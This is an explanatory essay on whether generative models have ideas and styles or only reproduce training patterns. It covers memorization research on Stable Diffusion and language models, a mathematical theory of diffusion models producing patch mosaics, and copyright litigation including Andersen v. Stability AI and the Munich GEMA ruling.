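# Do AI systems have ideas and styles, or only reproduce patterns from their training data?

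## Two ways of describing what a generative model does

Generative models, such as the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, are computer programs that produce text, pictures, music or other material. They are trained on very large collections of existing works, most of them by people. Users, journalists and engineers routinely describe these programs in words first used of people, saying that a program learned from books, knows some geography, had an idea or has a style. This is a mental description. Critics call it anthropomorphic, meaning that it credits a machine with human traits the machine lacks. They offer instead a statistical description, in which a model is a large set of numbers fitted to training data, and a computer calculates outputs from those numbers. The argument is older than electronic computers, but it matters in practice now because people base claims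 about copyright, credit and regulation on one description or the other.

Even a very short output can be described in both mental and statistical terms. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022), a researcher at Imperial College London, considered a program that receives the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and continues with "Neil Armstrong". In mental terms, somebody asked the program a question and it knew the answer. In statistical terms, the program received a string of words and computed which words would most probably come next in the kind of text that people write. Shanahan also gave the prompt "Twinkle twinkle", which the program continues with "little star", and some words about Frodo Baggins and the destruction of the ring, which it continues with "the Shire". A reader sees a fact about the world, a line of a rhyme and a fact about a novel, but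 the program does the same kind of computation in all three cases.

The two accounts can differ without competing. A person can describe a chess program as circuits and voltages, as software with a certain design, or as an opponent that wants to protect its queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) presents it as a strategy of attributing beliefs and desires to a system, then predicting that it will do what would be rational for an agent that had them. If the predictions work, he says, the system is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, read the stance as a practical device that makes no claim about what the system is really like. Dennett's wording seems bolder to me than that reading allows, since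 he requires only successful prediction for a system to count as intentional.

 On either reading, a correct account of the voltages does not refute the talk about the queen.

The two descriptions conflict when they predict different results. If the program knows who first walked on the Moon, it should still answer when the question is asked in French, reversed, or given a false name, whereas if it has only stored one common sentence, it should fail. An experiment can decide between the two. People also disagree when someone adds the word "just", as in "it just predicts the next word", because the speaker is also denying that the program does anything more, and that denial needs its own evidence.

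### How training sets the weights

Strictly speaking, a language model is a mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It calculates these probabilities through a long chain of simple arithmetic involving billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

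Training repeats one step a huge number of times. A training program takes a passage from the collection, finds the probability p that the model gives to the actual next token, and computes a penalty of −log p. If the model gives "Neil" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The program then uses calculus to work out which way to change each weight to lower the penalty, and adjusts all the weights slightly. To produce text, another program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. A chatbot runs this loop to produce each reply, then waits for the user's next message.

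A diffusion model is an image generator that makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a captioned picture. The network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The penalty is the squared difference between that estimate and the noise the program added, and the weights change as before. When the noise is heavy, very little of the original picture remains, so a good estimate has to draw on what pictures with such captions tend to look like. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many steps, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

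Both procedures are forms of imitation in that the training item supplies the right answer. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system produces its own attempts, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more probable. The score may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, whose developers used checkable rewards in addition to ordinary training.

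The mathematician Alan Turing experimented long before with a machine that learned from rewards and punishments. Turing (1950) defined a reward as a signal that makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur, and noted that this definition doesn't assume the machine has feelings. He also pointed out that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments receives, roughly, no more information than the number of them. This limit helps explain why developers begin by training models to imitate text. Every token of a book provides a separate correction, while a long attempt at a proof may receive only a single score.

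Shanahan argued that training on human ratings changes the statistical description very little, because the result is still a model of human text, slightly skewed towards what raters approve of. His argument applies less well to training on automatic checks, where an attempt can succeed because it is correct, even if nobody ever wrote anything like it. The model's outputs still come from fitted numbers, but those numbers are no longer fitted only to human works.

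### Memorizing and generalizing

The phrase "statistical derivation of human works" covers two very different situations. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), by the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, defines terms that help tell them apart. In their terms, a model has memorized a training item when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that item. Memorization happens during training and is a state of the model. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to output the copy. Regurgitation is when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user intended it.

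The *New York Times* gave an example when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its lawyers prompted GPT-4 with the openings of *Times* articles, and the model continued one investigation of New York's taxi trade almost word for word. The prompts ran from a sentence to several paragraphs, and the model produced the hundreds of matching words that followed. OpenAI called this misuse of its product. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the complaint by observing that a toothpick also contains the newspaper, if one measures its length finely enough and translates the digits into English. But a person would already need the article to choose a measurement that yields it, whereas GPT-4 produced text that was not in the prompts. Whether the law should treat such a model as a copy is a separate question.

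Cooper and Grimmelmann also insist that not all learning is memorization. Generalization means performing well on items that were not in the training data, or producing such items. Shanahan gives the example of a prompt that pairs "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", then ends with "crick, crack". The most likely continuation is "cruck". A program that only cut and pasted stretches of old text could not do this reliably, because the task requires applying the pattern to new letters.

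A single network can both memorize its training data and learn a general procedure from it. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments by Nanda and colleagues on small networks trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The networks first memorized pairs of sums and answers. They later formed a general procedure for adding, but the memorized answers interfered with it until further training removed them. So evidence that a model does one, such as an extracted training passage or a novel output, does not rule out that it also does the other.

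### From Lovelace to the stochastic parrot

In the 1840s the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine designed by Charles Babbage. She warned that the engine does not originate anything and does what people know how to order it to do. Alan Turing responded that Lovelace had no evidence that the engine could do more, but that this did not prove that no machine could.

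He then turned to the broader claim that a machine never does anything really new. He asked who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. He added that machines often surprised him, but this is poor evidence, since dice surprise people too. His better point was that people wrongly assume they see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it, and so see no merit in working them out. A theorem follows from its axioms, yet finding it can take centuries. Similarly, an output can follow from training data and arithmetic even if no one could have found it by inspecting the data. Lovelace's condition also applies less strictly now, because developers know how to order the training but could not have written down the resulting weights.

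The linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and their co-authors made the best-known modern objection in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that people use language to convey intentions to others who share common ground with them, whereas a language model's training data contain only the forms of language. On this view, readers supply the meaning they find in the output, and the model is a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) that haphazardly stitches together forms from its training data without reference to meaning. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that people are easily fooled into thinking a computer says something when it "just reproduced the patterns".

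Part of this argument is a claim about meaning, which experiments on a network can't settle alone. Freire and colleagues point out that the argument requires a theory in which meaning depends on things outside the text, such as objects and speakers' intentions. In other theories, a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words, and a language model's training captures those relations.

The rest of the parrot description is a claim about mechanism, and the evidence supports it less well. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors wrote that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Li and colleagues, whose experiment Freire and colleagues report, trained a GPT-like network only on moves from the board game Othello to predict legal moves. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when the experimenters altered that representation, the predictions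 changed. "Stitching together" is therefore a bad description of that network, although Othello is much simpler than the real world and a representation learned from text is not the same as acquaintance with the things the text is about.

Shanahan accepts everyday shorthand that describes machines as if they had minds, as long as nobody takes it too seriously. People who say the mail server "won't talk to the network" don't think that encouraging it would help. He thinks this shorthand can mislead more easily when applied to language models, so he recommends recalling how the system works before using words like "knows" and "believes". He also distinguishes the bare model from the chatbot built around it. In his view, the bare model can contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but neither of them knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

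Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a chatbot is only a next-word predictor, a reading he rejected in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He asks when a word is appropriate, and his answer is a matter of degree. In his account, we ordinarily use "belief" in situations where someone checks, for example, whether a pot is full of water and then speaks differently. A text-only chatbot cannot check. A system that takes in images, retrieves web pages, runs code or controls a robot comes closer, and each step reduces the need for caution in using the word. Many current assistants already do several of these things, so a conclusion about the language model alone does not automatically apply to them.

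### Anthropomorphism and the opposite error

Researchers often use "anthropomorphism" neutrally. Freire and colleagues apply it to any attribution of human-like properties to non-human things, warranted or not. In arguments about AI, however, the word is nearly always a criticism, so it is clearer to define it as the error of attributing to a non-human thing a human trait that it lacks. Anyone who makes this criticism then has to show that the thing lacks the trait. Showing that the speaker used a word from human life is not enough, because a sentence that uses one can still be true, as in "The jay remembers where it hid its acorns."

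The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 about programmers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He told them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, extend his complaint to words such as "reasoning", "recognize" and even "mistakes". They would rather people say what they use a system for. Their most persuasive point is that making the model the grammatical subject of every sentence obscures the responsibility of the company that built it. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the privacy organization EPIC, similarly call it technically inaccurate to say that generative AI learns, thinks or decides.

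McDermott's remedy, though, was to inspect such words, and an inspection could support a word or count against it. "Learning" shows why a blanket verdict is too quick. Generative models plainly learn in the sense that training improves their performance on new items. Whether they learn as a pupil does, by coming to see why something is so, is an open question. McDermott was right that a label proves nothing, and anyone who attributes understanding to a system needs evidence. But without evidence the attribution is only unproven, and showing it to be false would require showing that the system lacks the trait.

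The opposite error is to deny a system a trait because it is not human. Millière and Rathkopf call one form of this mechanistic chauvinism, in which a critic concludes that a model's competence is not real because its method differs from the human one, even though it performs as well as people do. In their example, a table of memorized sums doesn't amount to competence at addition, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but a general procedure does, even if no child ever learned to add that way.

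Millière and Rathkopf also warn against reading too much into a model's failures. Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether language models track grammar. They asked the model which was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities the model gave to each sentence. The probabilities often showed a sensitivity to grammar that the direct question missed. A wrong answer to the question was therefore weak evidence of ignorance, because answering it also required skill at judging sentences, which the experimenters did not mean to test. To guard against both biases, Millière and Rathkopf recommend empiricism, which the philosopher Elliott Sober called "the only prophylactic we need".

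### Two senses of "idea" and two of "style"

Evidence helps only once it is clear what the words attribute, and "idea" and "style" each have two senses that speakers slide between.

In one sense, an idea is content that someone can state, such as a thought, plan or construction, whoever or whatever produced it. Euclid's argument that the primes never run out contains an idea of this kind. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add one, every prime factor of the result is missing from the list. That idea is on the page even when nobody is reading it. In another sense, an idea is a mental event that occurs when a thinker grasps something, as when a student suddenly sees why Euclid adds one.

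The same sentence can be true in one of these senses and false in the other. If the student had never heard of Euclid, "She had a new idea" is true of the event on the bus but false of the content, which is more than two thousand years old. Or suppose someone shuffles a pack of cards printed with settings and crimes, and deals a murder on a night ferry. "The pack produced an idea for a novel" is true of the content, but false if it means that a thought occurred to the cards. Turing used the content sense when he spoke of injecting an idea into a machine, which responds and then falls quiet like a struck piano string. He wondered whether a machine could instead be "supercritical", so that one idea put in would yield a whole theory of further ones. Someone could count those ideas in a printout without deciding whether the machine understood any of them. Philosophers who hold that creativity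 requires intention would not consider that count enough to show that the machine was creative.

Style as pattern is a set of recognizable features shared by a group of works, whoever or whatever made them. Receipts from one make of cash register have a style in this sense because they share a typeface, column widths and odd abbreviations. Style as personal achievement is a way of working that an artist has formed and that explains why the works look as they do, though philosophers disagree about what forming a style involves. A painter who spends twenty years arriving at a way of handling light has this kind of style.

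A good forger reproduces the pattern of an artist's style, perhaps well enough to fool a museum. The style is still not the forger's achievement, because the forger's pictures have those features only because the artist's had them first. A machine's output could likewise show a stable pattern even if the machine achieved nothing, so proving that the pattern exists does not prove an achievement.

### Three questions for any case

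When someone says that a system learned from books, had an idea or has a style, it helps to ask what they mean. "The system" may refer to the bare weights, the chatbot built around them or the company that runs it, and what they say about it may have either of the senses above.

Experiments can support a claim about a model only if some finding could count against it. The claim "it memorized this song" has a fairly definite test, which it fails if a thorough attempt to reconstruct the song recovers nothing substantial. To show that "it planned this line" is false, researchers would have to look inside the network. The same requirement applies to the claim that a system merely reproduces patterns.

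*A Catalog of "AI" Art Analogies*, by the computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann, collects the comparisons people make when they argue about AI art. Hertzmann observes that people who say a model learns as human artists do usually want to conclude that training on artists' work is legitimate. People who call a model a blurry JPEG, a lossy copy of its data, suggest that it regurgitates. Neither conclusion follows from the comparison alone. Human artists are not allowed to copy whatever they like, so learning as they do would not justify every use of a picture. And a model that regurgitates some works may still have generalized from the rest.

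## Stable Diffusion and the claim that its images are collages

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model that Stability AI released in 2022 for anyone to download and run. In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI and two companies with related products, Midjourney and DeviantArt, on behalf of themselves and other artists. Their complaint called Stable Diffusion "merely a complex collage tool", as Sobel (2024), a legal scholar at Cornell Tech, reports in *Elements of Style*. The artists argued that the program makes every picture by combining the user's prompt with copies of copyrighted images. Every output would then be a derivative work, a new work based on an existing one, which requires permission from the copyright owner of the original.

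A collage consists of pieces cut from particular pictures. If Stable Diffusion makes collages, its weights must contain such pieces, and a careful search of its output should find some of them.

### The claim in court

In October 2023, Judge William Orrick of the federal court in Northern California dismissed most of the first complaint, which he found "defective in many respects", according to the Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* (2024). He allowed the artists to amend it and let one claim stand, that Stability AI had copied their works to train the model. He also asked them to explain what they meant by saying that Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of the training images. If they meant that it contained mathematical instructions for reconstructing those images, they had to say so and give facts that made the claim plausible.

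Ten artists signed the next version, the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which also named a fourth company, Runway AI. The complaint describes the outputs as "derived entirely and exclusively" from what the model has extracted from its training data. The artists now cited research papers in which diffusion models had reproduced training images. They also cited a boast by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them.

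In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Orrick let the copyright claims in this version proceed against all four companies. He saw no obstacle in principle to a model containing a picture as a set of mathematical representations, just as a film is still a film on a videotape or a disc. He did not find that Stable Diffusion contains any pictures, because on a motion to dismiss a judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks only whether they would support a claim. Stability AI said that any reproduction of a training image was a glitch, the artists said it was by design, and Orrick left the dispute for later. He permanently dismissed the claim that Stability AI had stripped signatures and other copyright information from the artists' works, because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical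 to one of those works.

Judge Orrick has scheduled the summary judgment hearing for September 29, 2027. He can then decide claims without a trial if the important facts are beyond dispute. He has not set a trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Meanwhile, researchers have been testing the factual question.

### Getting training images back out

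The chief executive's boast cannot be literally true. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion was trained on 160 million pictures, so a two-gigabyte file has room for about 12 bytes per picture, enough for about a dozen letters of text. A single picture at the model's resolution of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 color values. No compression method could fit 160 million different photographs into that file and return near-exact copies of them all. But 12 bytes is only an average, and a model could still store a few pictures in detail if it stored very little about the rest.

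Nasr and colleagues looked for those few. (Other researchers usually cite the paper as Carlini and colleagues, after another lead author.) They expected a model to be most likely to memorize pictures that appeared many times in its training data. During training, each copy of a picture corrects the weights separately, and all those corrections push towards the same result. So the researchers used a second network to find near-duplicates among the 160 million pictures, chose the 350,000 most duplicated, and gave Stable Diffusion their captions as prompts. They generated 500 pictures per caption, each from different random noise, for a total of 175 million.

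Different noise normally leads to a different picture, so if at least ten of the 500 pictures for one caption were nearly identical, the model had probably memorized something. To find such pictures, the researchers cut each one into 16 tiles and compared the tiles, because comparing whole pictures can wrongly match unrelated ones that have large gray backgrounds. They then checked the suspicious pictures against the training data.

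The researchers identified 94 training images with a strict numerical test, then brought the total to 109 by checking pictures by eye. That is about one in 3,200 of the pictures they tried to extract, which they had chosen as the most promising. Most of the recovered pictures were photographs of a recognizable person, and many others were products for sale, logos or posters. At most about a tenth were other kinds of art or graphics. About a third carried an explicit copyright notice restricting their use.

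Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The researchers had searched only among heavily duplicated pictures, so this alone doesn't show that rarer ones couldn't be recovered. But in a separate test of the 10,000 most unusual pictures, they recovered none. Imagen, a larger Google model trained for longer on fewer pictures, memorized more. The researchers recovered 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and three of the 500 most unusual.

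Duplication explains only part of the copying. The same team trained small models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny photographs, and recovered 1,280 of them from about a million generated pictures. When they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the collection and trained again, they still recovered 986.

These figures describe models from 2022. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4 with far less computation. He also found what he calls template verbatims, which are largely intact copies of training images that a program can match only after masking part of the picture. These copies appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points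 out that the earlier searches needed outside help, such as captions or access to the training set. A count like 109 is a minimum, because it includes only the images that one method found, and nobody has tried every caption.

Stable Diffusion can reproduce some training images. Stability AI's word "glitch" may fairly describe how rarely this happens, but not why, since memorization results from the way training works. The search does not settle whether the model's images are collages, because Nasr and colleagues counted only near-copies of whole pictures. They deliberately excluded, for example, a generated portrait that was recognizably Barack Obama but matched no particular photograph. Their test would also miss a real collage if each piece came from a different magazine. Hertzmann wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet studied whether the models copy bits and pieces. He expected this to be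 hard to study because there are so many possible combinations and because fragments can match without having been copied.

### Why a perfect fit could only return training images

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), Kamb and Ganguli worked out mathematically what a diffusion model would produce if its training succeeded perfectly, instead of searching a model's output for fragments of training images.

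In symbols, the noisy picture y that the network receives in training is a mixture of a training picture x and random noise ε:

y = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

The number α is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost nothing else. Removing the network's estimate of the noise from y gives a guess at the clean picture. Because the penalty is a squared error, the best possible guess is the average of all the pictures that y might have come from, with the more probable ones counting for more. During training, y can only have come from a training picture. If the training pictures are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the ideal denoiser D is therefore a weighted average of them:

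D(y) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

wᵢ = exp( −‖y − √α · xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − α) ) / Z

The term ‖y − √α · xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the noisy picture and a faded version of training picture i, and Z is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. These weights are shares in an average and are unrelated to the weights inside a network. The closer the noisy picture is to a training picture, the larger that picture's share.

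With this denoiser, each step of generation moves the picture a little towards D(y). At first the picture is almost all noise, so the shares are nearly equal and D(y) is a blur of the entire training set. But the noise is bound to be slightly closer to some training pictures than to others. Those get larger shares, so the next steps move the picture towards them, which increases their shares again. By the end one training picture has practically the whole share, and the program outputs it.

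A diffusion model that fitted its training objective perfectly would therefore only output training images, picked at random. Real models usually produce something else, so Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality in the models' pictures must come from failing to reach the objective. An arbitrary failure would produce garbage, though, so they still had to explain why the models produce recognizable shoes and faces.

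### How a near miss makes new pictures

Their explanation starts from the design of convolutional networks, which many image generators use. Such a network computes each output pixel from a limited window of pixels around it, a property called locality. It also applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, so it processes a patch of sky the same way wherever the patch lies. If the input shifts left, the output shifts with it. This property is called translation symmetry, or equivariance.

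The ideal denoiser can't have either property because it compares the whole noisy picture with whole training pictures. So Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser with each property. Their formulas have the same form as the ideal denoiser's but average different things.

| Restriction on the denoiser | What it can generate |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Translation symmetry only | Training images shifted sideways, up or down |
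| Locality only | Mosaics of patches from different training images, each patch in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any training image, placed anywhere |

A training set of two images, one all black and one all white, shows how much difference locality makes. Each image is divided into four patches, with black as −1 and white as +1. Suppose that halfway through the process, at α = 0.5, the four patches of the noisy picture have brightness 0.9, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.6. Their sum is positive, so the picture as a whole is nearer to white. The ideal denoiser gives the white image a weight of 0.80 and the black one 0.20, so its guess for every patch, including the two dark ones, is about 0.6, a light gray. Further steps push all four patches towards white, and the result is the white training image.

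Applying the same formula to each patch separately gives guesses of 0.85, 0.51, −0.28 and −0.69, so each guess is light or dark to match its patch. The finished picture is half white and half black, and it is not in the training set. Each patch can end up white or black, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible pictures, of which 14 are new. With a hundred patches there would be more than 10³⁰ possible pictures.

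This toy example is simpler than the theory in one respect, because the windows in a real network overlap and neighboring pixels are not independent. In Kamb and Ganguli's black-and-white example, each window is three pixels by three, and every pixel of a finished picture must match the majority color of the window around it. That rules out many patterns, but the number of possible pictures still grows exponentially with their size. They also proved more generally that, if the process settles down at the end, every finished pixel has exactly the value of the central pixel of the training patch that most closely resembles its surroundings. They call the outcome a locally consistent patch mosaic.

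The theory can be tested picture by picture, because in the version of diffusion that Kamb and Ganguli study, the starting noise determines the result. They trained ordinary convolutional networks on four collections of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothes, CIFAR-10 photographs and celebrity faces. Then they gave the formula and the trained network the same noise and compared the two pictures. The formula works directly from the training images and needs no training, though the researchers did adjust one setting, the size of the window at each stage, to match the trained networks.

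The formula's predictions matched the networks' images with a median r² between about 0.9 and 0.96, depending on the network and the collection, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. The window shrinks as the noise disappears, and in the last stages it is less than about five pixels wide. One part of the picture can then turn into an extra leg because its window is too small to show how many legs the picture already has.

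The theory predicts a network's images less accurately when the network includes attention layers, which let the calculation for one part of a picture use information from every other part. Kamb and Ganguli tested a publicly available network of this kind, trained on CIFAR-10, with 100 starting noises. The theory's median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser that only memorizes. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to have formed a coherent object from the predicted mosaic, for instance by separating an animal-like shape from its background and smoothing the background. There is no full theory yet of how attention does this.

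Kamb and Ganguli's theory shows that a simpler, related model makes patch mosaics, and that some of the mosaic structure remains when attention is added. It does not show that Stable Diffusion makes patch mosaics, because Stable Diffusion has attention layers, responds to prompts, and removes noise from a compressed representation of a picture instead of the pixels.

The design of the network also doesn't fully explain locality. The U-Net, one of the two kinds of network that Kamb and Ganguli tested, can in principle use the whole picture at once, but on most of the collections it behaved as if it used only small windows. On the celebrity faces it did use position, perhaps because eyes and mouths are in nearly the same place in every picture. This suggests that the training data help determine how local a network becomes. *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*,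 a later paper cited in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), states this view in its title.

### Two models with no training pictures in common

If a generated picture is a mosaic of training patches, one might expect a different training set to give a different picture. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They removed duplicates from a collection of celebrity photographs and drew two sets with no pictures in common. They trained one model on each set, then started both models from the same noise and compared the pictures they produced.

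With 100 photographs or fewer in each set, the models memorized their training pictures and each returned a near-copy of one, so the two results differed. With 1,000, each result still resembled a training picture but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled a photograph in either set. The researchers obtained similar results with pictures of bedrooms and with a second network design.

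This is compatible with the mosaic theory. A patch a few pixels wide, showing the edge of a cheek against a dark background, has close equivalents in thousands of photographs. If both training sets are large enough, almost any small patch in one will have a close match in the other, so mosaics made from either set can come out the same.

What the models converge on depends partly on how such networks work. Kadkhodaie and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way and trained a model on the results. Anyone could undo the scrambling, so no information was lost, but the model did much worse. The networks are suited to pictures with smooth areas and continuous outlines. Faces have both, so the networks need fewer examples to learn about them.

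In their complaint, the artists say that outputs are "derived entirely and exclusively" from the training data. This could mean that the outputs depend on having training images at all, or that they depend on which images those are. In the experiment, the large-set models certainly depended on having a training set of faces, but every photograph in the set could be swapped for another and the picture would stay nearly the same. Similarly, two pollsters who question different people can arrive at the same percentage. Each derives the figure from respondents' answers, but no single respondent makes a noticeable difference to it.

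How far this applies to Stable Diffusion is uncertain. Stable Diffusion has less room to memorize than the face models did, with fewer than six adjustable numbers per training picture instead of about 76, and this favors Stability AI. But its training pictures are larger and far more varied than small portraits, and the face experiment excluded the kind of duplicates that made extraction possible. The experiment also relied on a second, equally good set of faces. No second set of Karla Ortiz paintings exists to train on, so the output for a prompt that names her could depend heavily on the particular works she made.

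The one claim that survived Orrick's first order does not depend on the collage theory. To train a model on a picture, a company first has to download a copy of it, and the artists can object to that copying whether or not the picture left any trace in the weights. The law may still excuse the copying.

### Whether "collage" is the right word

Sobel thinks both sides should stop arguing about collage. In his view, the metaphor depends on distinguishing mechanical reproduction, such as a photocopier's, from intellectual reproduction, such as an art student's sketching in a museum, and nobody has managed to say where one ends and the other begins.

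Sobel's examples mostly answer people who defend the generators. One common defense is that the outputs are only similar to the training images, never the same. Sobel points out that a collage made from photocopied cuttings, with some enlarged and a blue wash painted over the result, is still a collage, although no piece is the same as the original. Another defense is that the models store only mathematical representations of patterns, not images. He replies that this is equally true of a laptop full of holiday photographs, because an image file is a set of numbers from which a computer can display a picture. He also faults the critics for not explaining what makes a human brain different. Photography complicates the distinction between mechanical copying and original work. People commonly think of a photograph as a mechanical record, but courts have long treated photographs as original works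 of their makers.

Sobel also argues that the line would have no legal importance even if someone found it. A person can infringe copyright with a paintbrush as well as with a photocopier. Infringement depends on what the copyist took from the work, so what matters is what a generator reproduces from its training images. People often call this "style", a word he thinks the law handles badly.

Sobel applies the same test to a rival metaphor. The legal scholar Matthew Sag compared generative AI to papier-mâché, in which scraps of newspaper may show through but the finished object does not meaningfully resemble any article. Sobel objects that papier-mâché works just as well with blank paper, whereas a model trained on blank pages would be useless, because the training works get their value as training data from the expression in them.

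The legal half of Sobel's argument is convincing. He also claims that there is "no meaningful answer" to whether Stable Diffusion is a collage machine. He is right that the word "collage" is vague, but the claim goes too far if it suggests that technical evidence can't help. People often use the word to make claims that are precise enough to test. Researchers can count how many training images a model returns. For small networks they can say how large the pieces are, and they can replace the training set to see whether the output changes. Experiments like these would show what the models reproduce, which Sobel himself wants to know.

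Kamb and Ganguli's theorem also provides a better defense of the collage metaphor than its users had in 2023. Under the theorem, every pixel in an idealized mosaic takes its value from a training patch, and only the arrangement is new. That is close to what people mean by a collage. The pieces don't have to be recognizable, just as a paper collage is still a collage if its maker cuts the magazines into confetti. Calling the output a collage also doesn't make it worthless. Hertzmann notes that some people compare AI art with sampling and collage to dismiss it as copying, while others do so to place it in a tradition, including hip-hop, that made new art forms out of existing recordings.

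The defense of the mosaic comparison does not support a particular artist's claim. A collage made from someone's photograph depends partly on that photograph, because a different one would have made a different collage. That connection is lost when the pieces are a few pixels wide and thousands of other pictures contain their equivalents. The word "exclusively" in the artists' complaint is also too strong, since the scrambled faces show that the network's design contributes something that is not in the pictures. The metaphor fits best as a collective complaint. Stability AI needed an enormous number of other people's pictures and did not ask them, even if hardly any of those people can identify which part of a finished image came from their work.

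## Song lyrics and novels inside language models

Copying is easier to establish in a language model than in an image generator because researchers can compare two texts word for word. If a user asks a chatbot for the words of a song and gets them, the answer is a copy. Lawyers disagree about whether the model contained a copy before the user asked. Its weights are numbers, and nobody can identify which ones hold the chorus. The model also uses the same numbers to write recipes and computer code.

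A company's legal risk depends on whether its model contains copies of books or only produces them on request. If the model only produces copies, the company can install a filter to block them. If the model is itself a copy, the company may infringe whenever it duplicates or distributes the weights, even with a filter. In The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026), the journalist Alex Reisner reports that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Stability AI and Meta, wasn't sure whether to say that models "contain" copies of books or that they hold instructions for making copies on request. If judges decide that a model contains copies, authors could ask them to order the model's destruction, and the company might have to train a new one from scratch on licensed material.

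### Two rulings in one week

On November 4, 2025, the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy of photographs belonging to the picture agency Getty Images. On November 11, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's language models contain copies of German song lyrics.

The plaintiff in Munich was GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. It sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos" and a children's birthday song. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI answered that its models don't store particular texts and that their parameters only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that the user who asks for a lyric is responsible for the copy.

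The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's output and found the matches too long and intricate to be a coincidence. They concluded that the text had to be fixed in the model's weights in some form. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the judges held that a set of probability values is such a form, because a person can recover the lyric from it with the help of a machine.

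OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, an EU rule that lets people copy works they can lawfully access to analyze them for patterns. The judges accepted that the exception can cover copies made while a company assembles its training data. They did not extend it to lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping a song goes beyond analyzing it. They also rejected the argument that users were to blame for the outputs, because OpenAI had chosen the data and trained the models, and the users had only typed simple requests for the lyrics.

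OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling, which was not yet final, and was considering its next steps. Some lawyers also objected. Bentazar (2025), in *Never Too Late*, a weekly digest from the copyright blog IPKat, summarizes a guest post in which Jakub Wyczik criticized the court for treating incidental memorization as reproduction. But music publishers suing Anthropic in the United States say the company wanted its models to memorize their lyrics. According to Authors Alliance's *On Memorization*, the publishers quote an internal report that such models "memorize A LOT, like a LOT." Copyright law doesn't usually require intent to copy, so whether memorization was incidental matters more to how much blame OpenAI deserves than to whether a copy exists.

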